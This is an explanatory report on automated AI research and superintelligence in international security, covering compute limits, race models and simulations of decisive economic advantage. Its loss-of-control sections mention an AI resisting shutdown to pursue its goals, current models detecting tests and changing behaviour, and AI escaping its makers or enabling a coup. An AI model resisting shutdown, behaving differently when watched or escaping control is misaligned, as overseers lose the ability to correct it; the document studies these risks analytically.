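# AI capabilities that promise strategic dominance and risk catastrophe

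## What the two capabilities are and what giving them up would mean

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build automated AI research and superintelligence, but none has fully achieved either. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems, with little or no human work. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many writers on international security argue that either capability could give one state a commanding military and economic lead. Often the same writers argue that either could end in a catastrophe for everyone, including the state that built it. If they are right on both counts, rival states have unusually strong reasons both to give up these capabilities and to pursue them.

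### From automated research to superintelligence

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting the weights until its output improves. People at AI companies have traditionally thought of better training methods, written the code, run the experiments and decided whether the results mean anything. Automating AI research means having AI models do this work.

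Some of this has already happened. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can take on a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) explained that such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

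*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment that illustrates automated AI research. The company gave a group of AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. In fully automated AI research, the agents would also choose the problems and how to score the results, and their aim would be to build a better model.

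In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, imagine the same thing at scale: 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research, working around the clock. They call fully autonomous research in which a population of AI systems designs its successors, generation after generation, an "intelligence recursion"; AI companies usually call it "recursive self-improvement". If each generation is better at research than the last, the next one may arrive sooner, and even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. An intelligence explosion is a recursion that speeds up so much that AI far surpasses human ability in a short time.

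Automating AI research may not speed it up that much. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. The company ran into a version of this when its models began writing far more code and human review of that code limited the pace. If people were no longer involved at all, Anthropic expects that the supply of computing power would set the pace. So a state could automate AI research and progress faster than its rivals without having an intelligence explosion.

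Most accounts place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, somewhere along this path, and superintelligence well beyond it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that a superintelligent system might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. That comparison conveys the distance, but a military example better shows what someone might do with such a system. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines because nobody can reliably find a submarine in deep water. Suppose a defence ministry asks its AI for a way to track them, and within weeks has a working design that its own laboratories had failed to produce for decades. Meanwhile, the same system is designing factories, finding security flaws in foreign computer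 networks and advising the foreign minister. Nobody knows whether such a tracking design is possible, but the example shows why Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a means of speeding up all later military innovation, rather than as a single innovation like an ordinary new weapon.

If only one state had such a system, it might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which upsets the nuclear balance, from a lesser superiority that lets a state subdue adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stay intact. Only the monopoly would let the leader dominate every rival. The economic counterpart, a decisive economic advantage, is a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more AI chips in effect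 has more workers, and it can spend what they earn on more chips.

The catastrophe that most worries these writers is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Rendall and colleagues explain that such a system could do harm without malice while pursuing some other goal, such as by consuming resources that people need, and that it would have a reason to resist shutdown, since shutdown would defeat almost any goal it had. An intelligence recursion makes the problem harder, because each generation of systems would shape the next faster than people could check the work. OpenAI, which is trying to automate its research, concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

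### Why states would limit training

A state that agrees to give up a capability will want to check that its rival has done the same. Inspectors can see chips but not ideas or code, which explains the attention to compute, the computing power (mainly AI chips) that developers need to train and run AI systems.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Once trained, the model is a file. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an external drive, so a government that deleted such a file could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to visit every small cluster in the world to police the use of a dangerous model, but they need to watch only the big ones to stop anyone from training it.

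Automated AI research strengthens the case for acting before a model capable of it exists. Such a model could make rapid progress on better algorithms just by running, and this danger is easy to miss because the model might do no direct harm. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophically dangerous successor, even if the first model is harmless by itself.

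Chips can also be counted in practice, at least for now, because a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, a scarce material that states have tried to restrict to control nuclear weapons.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest sketch of such a limit. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Barnett also works. The draft measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and would approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would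 need no permission. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. These limits are tight, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, four times the maximum.

A fixed ceiling on compute also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A dangerous model that today needs a hundred times the permitted amount would fit under the ceiling in a little over four years at the slow rate, and in a little over one year at the fast rate. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, with interviews and whistleblowers among the means of enforcement.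 Such research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips, and if AI systems can do it themselves, rules for human researchers lose most of their effect.

Anthropic is less hopeful about detection. It warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that they use general-purpose equipment. Barnett and Scher would answer that a register of chips is meant to make training runs harder to conceal. But the register does not exist yet, and Barnett expects chips to spread more widely if governments do nothing.

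### What a state would forgo

Under the Scher draft, states and companies could keep using today's AI systems and train small new ones. They would give up everything beyond that, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would mean forgoing beneficial AI capabilities and the American technological lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking that inspections leak secrets. The sacrifice would be unequal, because the leader would give up a lead it already has, while the follower would give up a chance of overtaking and gain some protection against being left behind for good.

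OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the potential upsides enormous while treating the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. The benefits may even include safety, since OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and on defences against other dangerous AI. A government that fully accepts the danger might therefore want the capability as a remedy for it.

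By contrast, an AI system that can guide people step by step through making and spreading a pathogen is useful mainly to terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with such a system could do far worse. A great power would lose very little by banning it, because it has its own trained biologists and other ways of threatening its rivals. It would gain a good deal of safety, and so would every other government. States can therefore share an interest in such a ban without trusting each other much.

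The incentives are different for a capability that might decide the contest between great powers. If only one state holds back, its rival may come to dominate it. If both continue, either may lose control of what it builds, and both would suffer. Each wants the other to stop, but has a reason to continue until it is sure the other has stopped. The risk of destruction does not remove that reason, because a state that stops alone is still exposed to an accident by its rival as well as to its rival's victory. Some capabilities fall into both categories. The ability to hack power grids appeals to both terrorists and militaries, and Hendrycks and colleagues observe that militaries want precisely the hazardous capabilities that a moratorium would target.

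The rivals' position can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on what a state prefers when it is confident that the other side is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back too, and prefers racing if it does not. Good inspections could be enough to secure restraint in an assurance game, because only trust is missing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will cheat even on a partner it trusts, so inspections help only if detected violations bring a penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose imposing that penalty through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

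### Three claims that can come apart

The view that these capabilities are the hardest to give up bundles together three claims:

- Dominance: a state that obtains the capability well before its rivals can use it to dominate them.
- Catastrophe: building the capability carries a serious risk of disaster for everyone.
- No agreement: states therefore cannot agree to forgo it.

It's easy to slide from one of these to the next, but each can be true without the others.

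If developers learn to keep superintelligent systems under control, dominance could be achievable and catastrophe unlikely. The contest would then resemble older races for a superior weapon, and the winner would have no reason to regret winning. But the lead might turn out to be worth little. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and the view of others that spies would soon erase any advantage. If these sceptics are right, states would not gain dominance but would still run the same grave risk of losing control, because an AI system can escape its makers whether or not it could have won them a war.

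The last claim also does not follow from the other two. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. When that harm is great enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. Whether states can agree thus depends on how large the danger is relative to the benefit, which the words "dominance" and "catastrophe" do not specify.

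Agreement could also fail even if both of the other claims are false. Governments act on their beliefs about a capability, so a mistaken belief that it brings dominance would be enough to keep them racing. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a state that leads in strategic AI capabilities, or merely thinks it does, may refuse to work with a rival even on AI safety because it fears the rival would use the cooperation to catch up.

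## The arguments that one capability brings both dominance and catastrophe

The argument that one machine could give people enormous power and also escape their control is older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but Good did not explain how to make it docile.

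### From an intelligence explosion to a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asked how fast such an explosion would go and who would come out on top. Bostrom wrote the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is roughly how much effort the next gain takes. While people do the research, optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Once the system does most of the research, optimization power grows with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, ability grows faster still. But if recalcitrance rises faster than ability, progress slows even though machines do all the work, a case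 Good left out when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Bostrom then compared the leader's head start with the duration of the explosion. If the explosion takes a few weeks and the nearest competitor is six months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else begins and could then hold a decisive strategic advantage. If the explosion takes ten years, a competitor six months behind has plenty of time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks.

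### The arithmetic of a recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues assume only a tenfold overall speed-up in research from 10,000 AI copies, each working at 100 times human pace. Those copies would do as much work as a million researchers working around the clock.

Even a tenfold speed-up would turn a short lead into a large one. Suppose one country starts its recursion six months before its rival. By the time the rival starts, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the rival then moves just as fast, it stays six months behind on the calendar but five years behind in technology, a gap like the one between armies whose equipment is a generation apart.

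The estimate that a million researchers would speed up progress only tenfold allows for the parts of research that extra thinking cannot hurry. The main question is whether it allows enough for them, which Amdahl's law can help check. Suppose AI makes thinking and coding a hundred times faster but experiments take as long as before. Research as a whole becomes ten times faster only if experiments make up no more than about 9% of the time it takes today. If they make up a quarter, the speed-up is a little under four, and a decade of progress takes more than two and a half years.

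There are reasons to expect the larger share. A training run that needs three months on a given cluster of chips will take three months however quickly its designer thinks. The copies also run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. And 10,000 copies of one system may all have the same ideas. But better researchers could learn more from smaller experiments, and might design better chips. The arithmetic assumes that these gains roughly keep up with the bottlenecks, and measurements of progress in automating research are only beginning to test that assumption.

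Many experts think a speed-up of this size is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' reply that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before it has any effect.

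### Two tiers of military advantage

The lesser of Hendrycks and colleagues' two tiers, "subnuclear dominance", leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. A state with this advantage could beat a rival's conventional forces with better drones, cyberattacks and much faster production. It could therefore win a fight over an island or a shipping lane, because the rival would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over either. But it could not safely invade the rival or overthrow its government.

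To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would also have to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might be unwilling to lose even one major city to win an all-out war with China. If 100 warheads survive a first strike and the defence stops 95, the other five could destroy five cities. The leader would also have to be sure its new system worked before using it, but could test the whole system only in a nuclear war.

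*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, raises a related doubt about what AI can do for a commander. An AGI might find the option with the best odds, but taking it would still be a gamble. Superintelligence could improve the odds a great deal without giving a president the near-certainty that a disarming strike requires.

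Much of the urgency in the dominance argument comes from the upper tier. A state that expects to keep its nuclear deterrent can survive losing the AI race, so it has much less reason to rush an unsafe system into use than a state that expects to lose its independence.

### Why the same route leads to loss of control

Engineers usually make a machine safe by letting early versions fail where failure does little harm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this method fails in the later stages of a recursion, because nobody can test those stages safely. A developer can find out whether a set of controls will contain a superintelligence only by building one. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results carry over to stronger ones, and Katzke and Futerman warn that control methods may not work across orders of magnitude in ability. Tests can also mislead because, as Rendall and colleagues point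 out, today's leading AI systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

Small risks also add up when each generation of AI systems builds the next. If each handover carries a 1% chance that the new system acquires goals its makers did not intend and nobody notices, the chance of at least one such failure is almost 10% over ten generations and about 40% over fifty. These figures are only an illustration, and the real risks would not be independent, since a well-made system might catch its successor's faults and a badly made one might hide them. But developers should not accept the risk of the whole sequence just because the risk at each step is small.

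Careful checking would reduce the danger, but it would also shrink the leader's lead. At ten times the normal pace, stopping work for a one-month safety review gives up what would normally be ten months of progress. Speed makes winning valuable, but it also increases the progress lost during a review, so a government that believes the dominance argument will be under the greatest pressure to skip it.

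Hendrycks and colleagues compare this pressure to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race would reason the same way and accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control.

### Compton's threshold

The builders of the atomic bomb considered a similar risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans and burn up the world. Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if calculations had put the chance above about three in a million. He preferred "the slavery of the Nazis" to taking such a chance with all of humanity. The calculations showed that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the project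 went ahead.

A 10% risk of losing control is more than 33,000 times Compton's limit. Staying within that limit over fifty generations of AI systems would require each handover to have no more than about a six in 100 million chance of failing.

The comparison has weaknesses. The threshold comes from a 1959 interview, long after the decision, and may be more definite than Compton's thinking at the time. More importantly, the physicists had equations for how quickly a fireball loses heat, and nobody has similar equations for the goals of a future AI system. A government could adopt Compton's threshold today but couldn't tell whether it had met it. The double-digit figure is the level of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues fear officials would accept, not a measurement.

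Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could accept such a risk without being reckless. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system instead, and it regards Chinese domination and a Chinese loss of control as equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will prefer the 10% risk and go ahead. It only compares the danger with the one from its rival, without asking, as Compton did, whether the danger is small.

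China can make the same calculation. If both countries go ahead with a project, each with an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. One remedy would be to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%, which in this example would make restraint the safer choice for the United States.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, direct their argument at people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China can. They accept the premises of that view and try to show that racing defeats its own purpose. The reasoning runs as follows:

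1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States put their survival first, and they understand what superintelligence would do.
3. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence, and would have reason to attack it.
4. A system that can defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control.
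5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.
6. Each state is therefore better off if neither builds it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise requires a very fast jump in ability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. The jump must also overcome nuclear deterrence. Both conditions increase the danger to the racer, because a nuclear-armed rival would fear a sudden end to deterrence most, and a very fast jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

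Secrecy does not solve the racing state's problem. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps pace. If they cannot, the rival may see force as its only option and might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, in the hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways around the danger of war. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it is not racing, and the main reason for an American race disappears. The United States might hide the project, but this is hard because the project needs enormous buildings and power supplies. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race is close, and nobody has the spare time for safety that a large lead was supposed to provide.

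They conclude that the two states are in a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to the state it leaves behind. (Their table gives this result only if the column player's payoff comes first, which reverses the usual order.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even quite poor inspections could provide enough assurance.

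That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff is V, a state should hold back when the chance that its rival will hold back is above 1 ÷ (11 − V). As V rises from 2 to 9, the necessary chance rises from 11% to 50%. If V is above 10, no amount of trust is enough, because the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on whether the dangers make a lone victory worth less than mutual restraint.

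### What a racer could deny

A proponent of racing could first dispute the claim that rivals would attack. Katzke and Futerman treat awareness as almost all-or-nothing, so that a rival either understands superintelligence and would fight to stop it, or does not and poses no threat. But a government might believe in superintelligence enough to spend $100 billion on it, yet doubt it too much to bomb a nuclear power. A proponent of racing may also worry that a rival who doesn't understand superintelligence now will understand it in three years.

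Rendall and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, and doubt that an attack could eliminate a rival's whole programme. But they think governments might risk war if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to stop a shift in the balance of power. So the racer can reasonably deny that an attack is likely early in the race, but this is much harder to deny near the end, when the racer most needs to be left alone.

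The racer could also deny that control is difficult. Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that it is more likely, and would be worse, if superintelligence arrives quickly enough to give a military advantage. A racer who thinks the chance of losing control is one in a thousand can accept this argument and keep racing. Persuading that racer to stop would require separate evidence that control is hard.

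Racing to build powerful AI could threaten democracy at home, which is a problem for people who want America to win for democracy's sake. An AI system that takes orders from a small group could help that group stage a coup, and a secret crash programme gives courts and legislatures little chance to object. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. The two most likely routes in this estimate are a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. The second is the outcome that supporters of racing fear. Torges describes the inputs as gut estimates, so the results are more useful for comparing the routes than for judging how much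 to worry about them.

Another reply is that a country could gain dominance through economic growth, without a sudden military leap. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country in AI could grow until it overshadowed everyone else, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. A rival would find it hard to justify a war over another country's growth. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see a gradual lead coming and could act early, and that the technology would spread across borders in the meantime. That seems right for many technologies, but it's less certain for one that depends on scarce chips and can stay inside the leader's data centres.

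The racer's best reply, though, is to accept every danger on the list and argue that the other side will race anyway. This is consistent with the trust dilemma, in which the outcome depends on whether a state can check that its rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating also reveal military secrets. A superintelligence project would partly avoid this problem, since its giant data centres look different from ordinary civilian AI and no economy yet depends on its results. Katzke and Futerman admit that checking becomes harder if developers can spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

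The suggestion that rational states would hardly need enforcement goes too far. Two rational governments can still disagree about V, the value of a lone victory. If one suspects that the other puts V above 10, it will stop trusting that government, and it can't learn what that government wants by observing its data centres.

### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) reach a similar conclusion about racing, but their argument doesn't depend on the racers' premises. They warn of three risks, which are being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of AI. People in Washington can easily forget the risk of being overtaken. At most one country can win, and if the United States decides to race, a competitor that was not trying very hard before may join in.

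Their account of war rests on much weaker assumptions than the Manhattan Trap does, since it doesn't require any state to be close to a decisive advantage. Inspectors can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may each believe that they are ahead. One of them may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. A race would also encourage states to hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps including decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave leaders less time to discover a mistake. Even a groundless fear of a disarming strike could make a government quicker to fire first. The race could therefore cause a nuclear war even if James Fearon is right that superintelligence would not overcome nuclear deterrence.

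Rendall and colleagues stress that the risk of losing control depends heavily on the least careful developer. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If many groups judge separately whether a system is safe to build, the most optimistic group determines whether it gets built. A race makes this worse because it leaves less time for safety research and makes rivals reluctant to share the results of that research.

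A serious counterargument is that a comfortable lead is itself a safety measure, because the leader can use some of it to work out how to control AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, on the website Situational Awareness, predicts a century of military progress in under a decade. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China will not attack while the United States pulls ahead and will afterwards accept American terms. It also assumes that the American government will want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. The last objection is the strongest, because a lead only provides time, and the dominance argument gives the leader reasons to use that time to extend the lead.

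### How capability could fail to become power

The arguments so far move quickly from having the best AI to dominating the world. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the steps in between. It assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and considers how the United States or China could turn it into wealth and influence. The AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS concludes that the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable, and describes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance of power, each with limits.

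*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists economic growth and productive capacity first. It observes that economic strength and general-purpose technologies have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons. For the leader to benefit, its companies must adopt AGI, and its factories and power stations must keep up with the new designs. A follower that adopts the technology more widely could gain more than the country that invented it. A lead lasts only if the leader reinvests its gains fast enough to keep widening the gap, a condition that RAND, an American research organisation, includes in its model of decisive economic advantage.

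Another mechanism is influence over the world's information. If people everywhere get their news and advice from one country's AI systems, that country gains subtle influence over what they believe. But a government can block foreign services, as China already does with many American ones, and people who suspect a system of propaganda may stop trusting it. The leading country would probably gain the most influence in countries without their own alternative, and the least in the rival it most wants to weaken.

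New military capabilities fit the dominance argument most closely. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would bring strategic surprise only if armed forces built it into their actual capabilities, which takes equipment, training and new plans. Cyberattack is the most likely exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. But Perry World House notes that no cyberattack has ever disabled an entire society, even in the war in Ukraine. That record is useful for judging human hackers, but it is rather weak evidence of what a system far better than any of them could do.

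CNAS also counts large-scale misalignment or loss of control as a mechanism, which sensibly connects the argument about dominance to the one about catastrophe. A serious accident short of global catastrophe could wreck the leader's own networks and economy but spare its rival's. However, operators might contain the failure, or the damage might spread to the rival and leave neither ahead.

The remaining mechanism covers the political effects of these changes. If AGI puts millions of people out of work, a country could lead the world in technology but be too divided to use its lead. CNAS therefore recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society. Public anger could equally push a government to share the gains and come out stronger, so it is hard to predict whom these effects would favour.

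CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if a lead can be temporary, and if theft would work for the United States, it should work for China too.

A defender of the dominance argument can object that most of these limits apply to AGI, while the argument is about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence as their subject for this reason, and they concede that the advantage from AGI might come from spreading it through the economy rather than from inventing it. A superintelligent system could also help to remove the obstacles by designing factories and planning the reorganisation of the army. But people or machines would still have to build the factories, and ministers would have to trust the plan enough to act on it. The tenfold speed-up in Hendrycks and colleagues' calculation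 applies to AI research. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need a similar speed-up in its factories and armed forces before the rival caught up.

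## Mathematical models of lasting leads and of races

How fast rivals can catch up partly determines whether one country can use AI to dominate them. Each country's decision to race depends on how it weighs victory against disaster. Economists and game theorists have modelled both. Their models show which combinations of forces would let a lead last or make racing rational, but not how strong those forces actually are.

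### How an economic lead could widen

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies after AGI arrives, one of which has a head start. New technology usually spreads, so latecomers catch up. Sytsma looked for the conditions under which a head start would grow instead, and followed four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- technology: how productive each country's AI and methods are
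- deployment: how widely its economy uses AI
- hardware: the chips, data centres and power supplies that run the AI
- capital: everything else that people invest in, such as factories and machinery

Each gap widens the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise the leading country's income, so it can buy more chips and use still more AI. The follower narrows the gaps by copying the technology, using it in its own companies and building its own data centres.

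Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's and its use of AI also gives it twice as much effective labour per person. In Sytsma's equations, the leader's income per person would be about 2.6 times the follower's at first, and four times once investors had built the factories and machinery to match.

When chips are plentiful, a lead shrinks only if the forces that close the gaps are stronger than the feedback between technology and use:

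β × ρ < λ<sub>x</sub> × λ<sub>z</sub>

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λs are the rates at which the technology gap and the deployment gap would close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would close quickly by themselves, halving about every three and a half years. Each λ is then 0.2, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the left-hand side is 0.81 and the lead grows anyway, an effect Sytsma calls a flywheel.

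An intelligence explosion breaks the condition. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, the technology gap widens by itself, λ<sub>x</sub> becomes negative, and the right-hand side falls below zero, while the left-hand side can't be negative. An explosion is therefore sufficient for a lead that keeps growing. The flywheel example shows that it isn't necessary, which is Sytsma's most important finding. A country could pull away permanently even if its technology kept leaking to its rival and its AI never sped up its own development.

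Sytsma considers four cases, in which chips are either plentiful or scarce and investment responds either quickly or slowly. When chips are plentiful, slow investment delays the leader's gains but doesn't change whether the gap widens. A chip shortage matters more. It limits how much AI the leader can use, which at first protects the follower. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips, the shortage begins to favour the leader, because only the richer country can afford to overcome it. When chips are scarce and investment is also slow, the same process takes longer but can still widen the gap.

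### How often leads became decisive

Nobody knows how strong these forces are, so Sytsma drew the values at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three months to two years. In about 79% of the simulations, the gap kept widening, which is Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage.

That figure covers very different outcomes. In 2,024 runs, just over half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires an annual growth rate about 26 percentage points higher for 20 years. In the other runs with a widening gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end, a smaller difference than exists between many neighbouring countries today.

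A longer head start mostly affected the size of the lead. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached a hundredfold lead after a three-month head start, and 62% did after a two-year one. The share of runs in which the gap closed stayed at about one in five.

Of the 2,024 hundredfold leads, 1,942 (96%) involved an intelligence explosion. Another 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware, and only two came from the flywheel alone, since a country that uses more and more AI soon runs short of chips. The leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times as rich with an explosion, and longer by the other routes.

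The 96% partly reflects how Sytsma set up the simulations. The technology gap could close at a rate of up to 0.30 or widen at a rate of up to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Comparing the two groups is more informative. Of the roughly 2,500 runs with an explosion, 78% produced a hundredfold lead, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 without one. So a country can pull far ahead without an explosion, but in these simulations it seldom did so within 20 years.

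The upper limit of that range is a strong assumption. If nothing else affected the gap, a leader whose technology was twice as good as the follower's would have technology four times as good after 17 months and sixteen times as good after another 17. Sytsma based the upper limit on estimates that automated research could make software progress three to six times faster, and assumed that a quarter of the speed-up would be unavailable to the follower. If only a tenth were unavailable, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 0.21.

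Sytsma also had no data for β and ρ, and let each vary between 0 and 1. Their product then averages 0.25, while the forces that close the gap, on the other side of the condition, cannot exceed 0.108. This biases the simulations towards widening gaps, so the 79% is not the probability that a real lead would last.

Falling costs could help a follower more than these ranges allow. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that an AI capability, once demonstrated, tends to get cheaper to reproduce as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. But in an essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma uses the example of DeepSeek to argue that matching a rival's models is only part of catching up. A follower with an efficient model can close the gap in ability and still have fewer data centres and fewer companies that use AI.

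### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma then tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold lead by acting once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold leads that each policy prevented.

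| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

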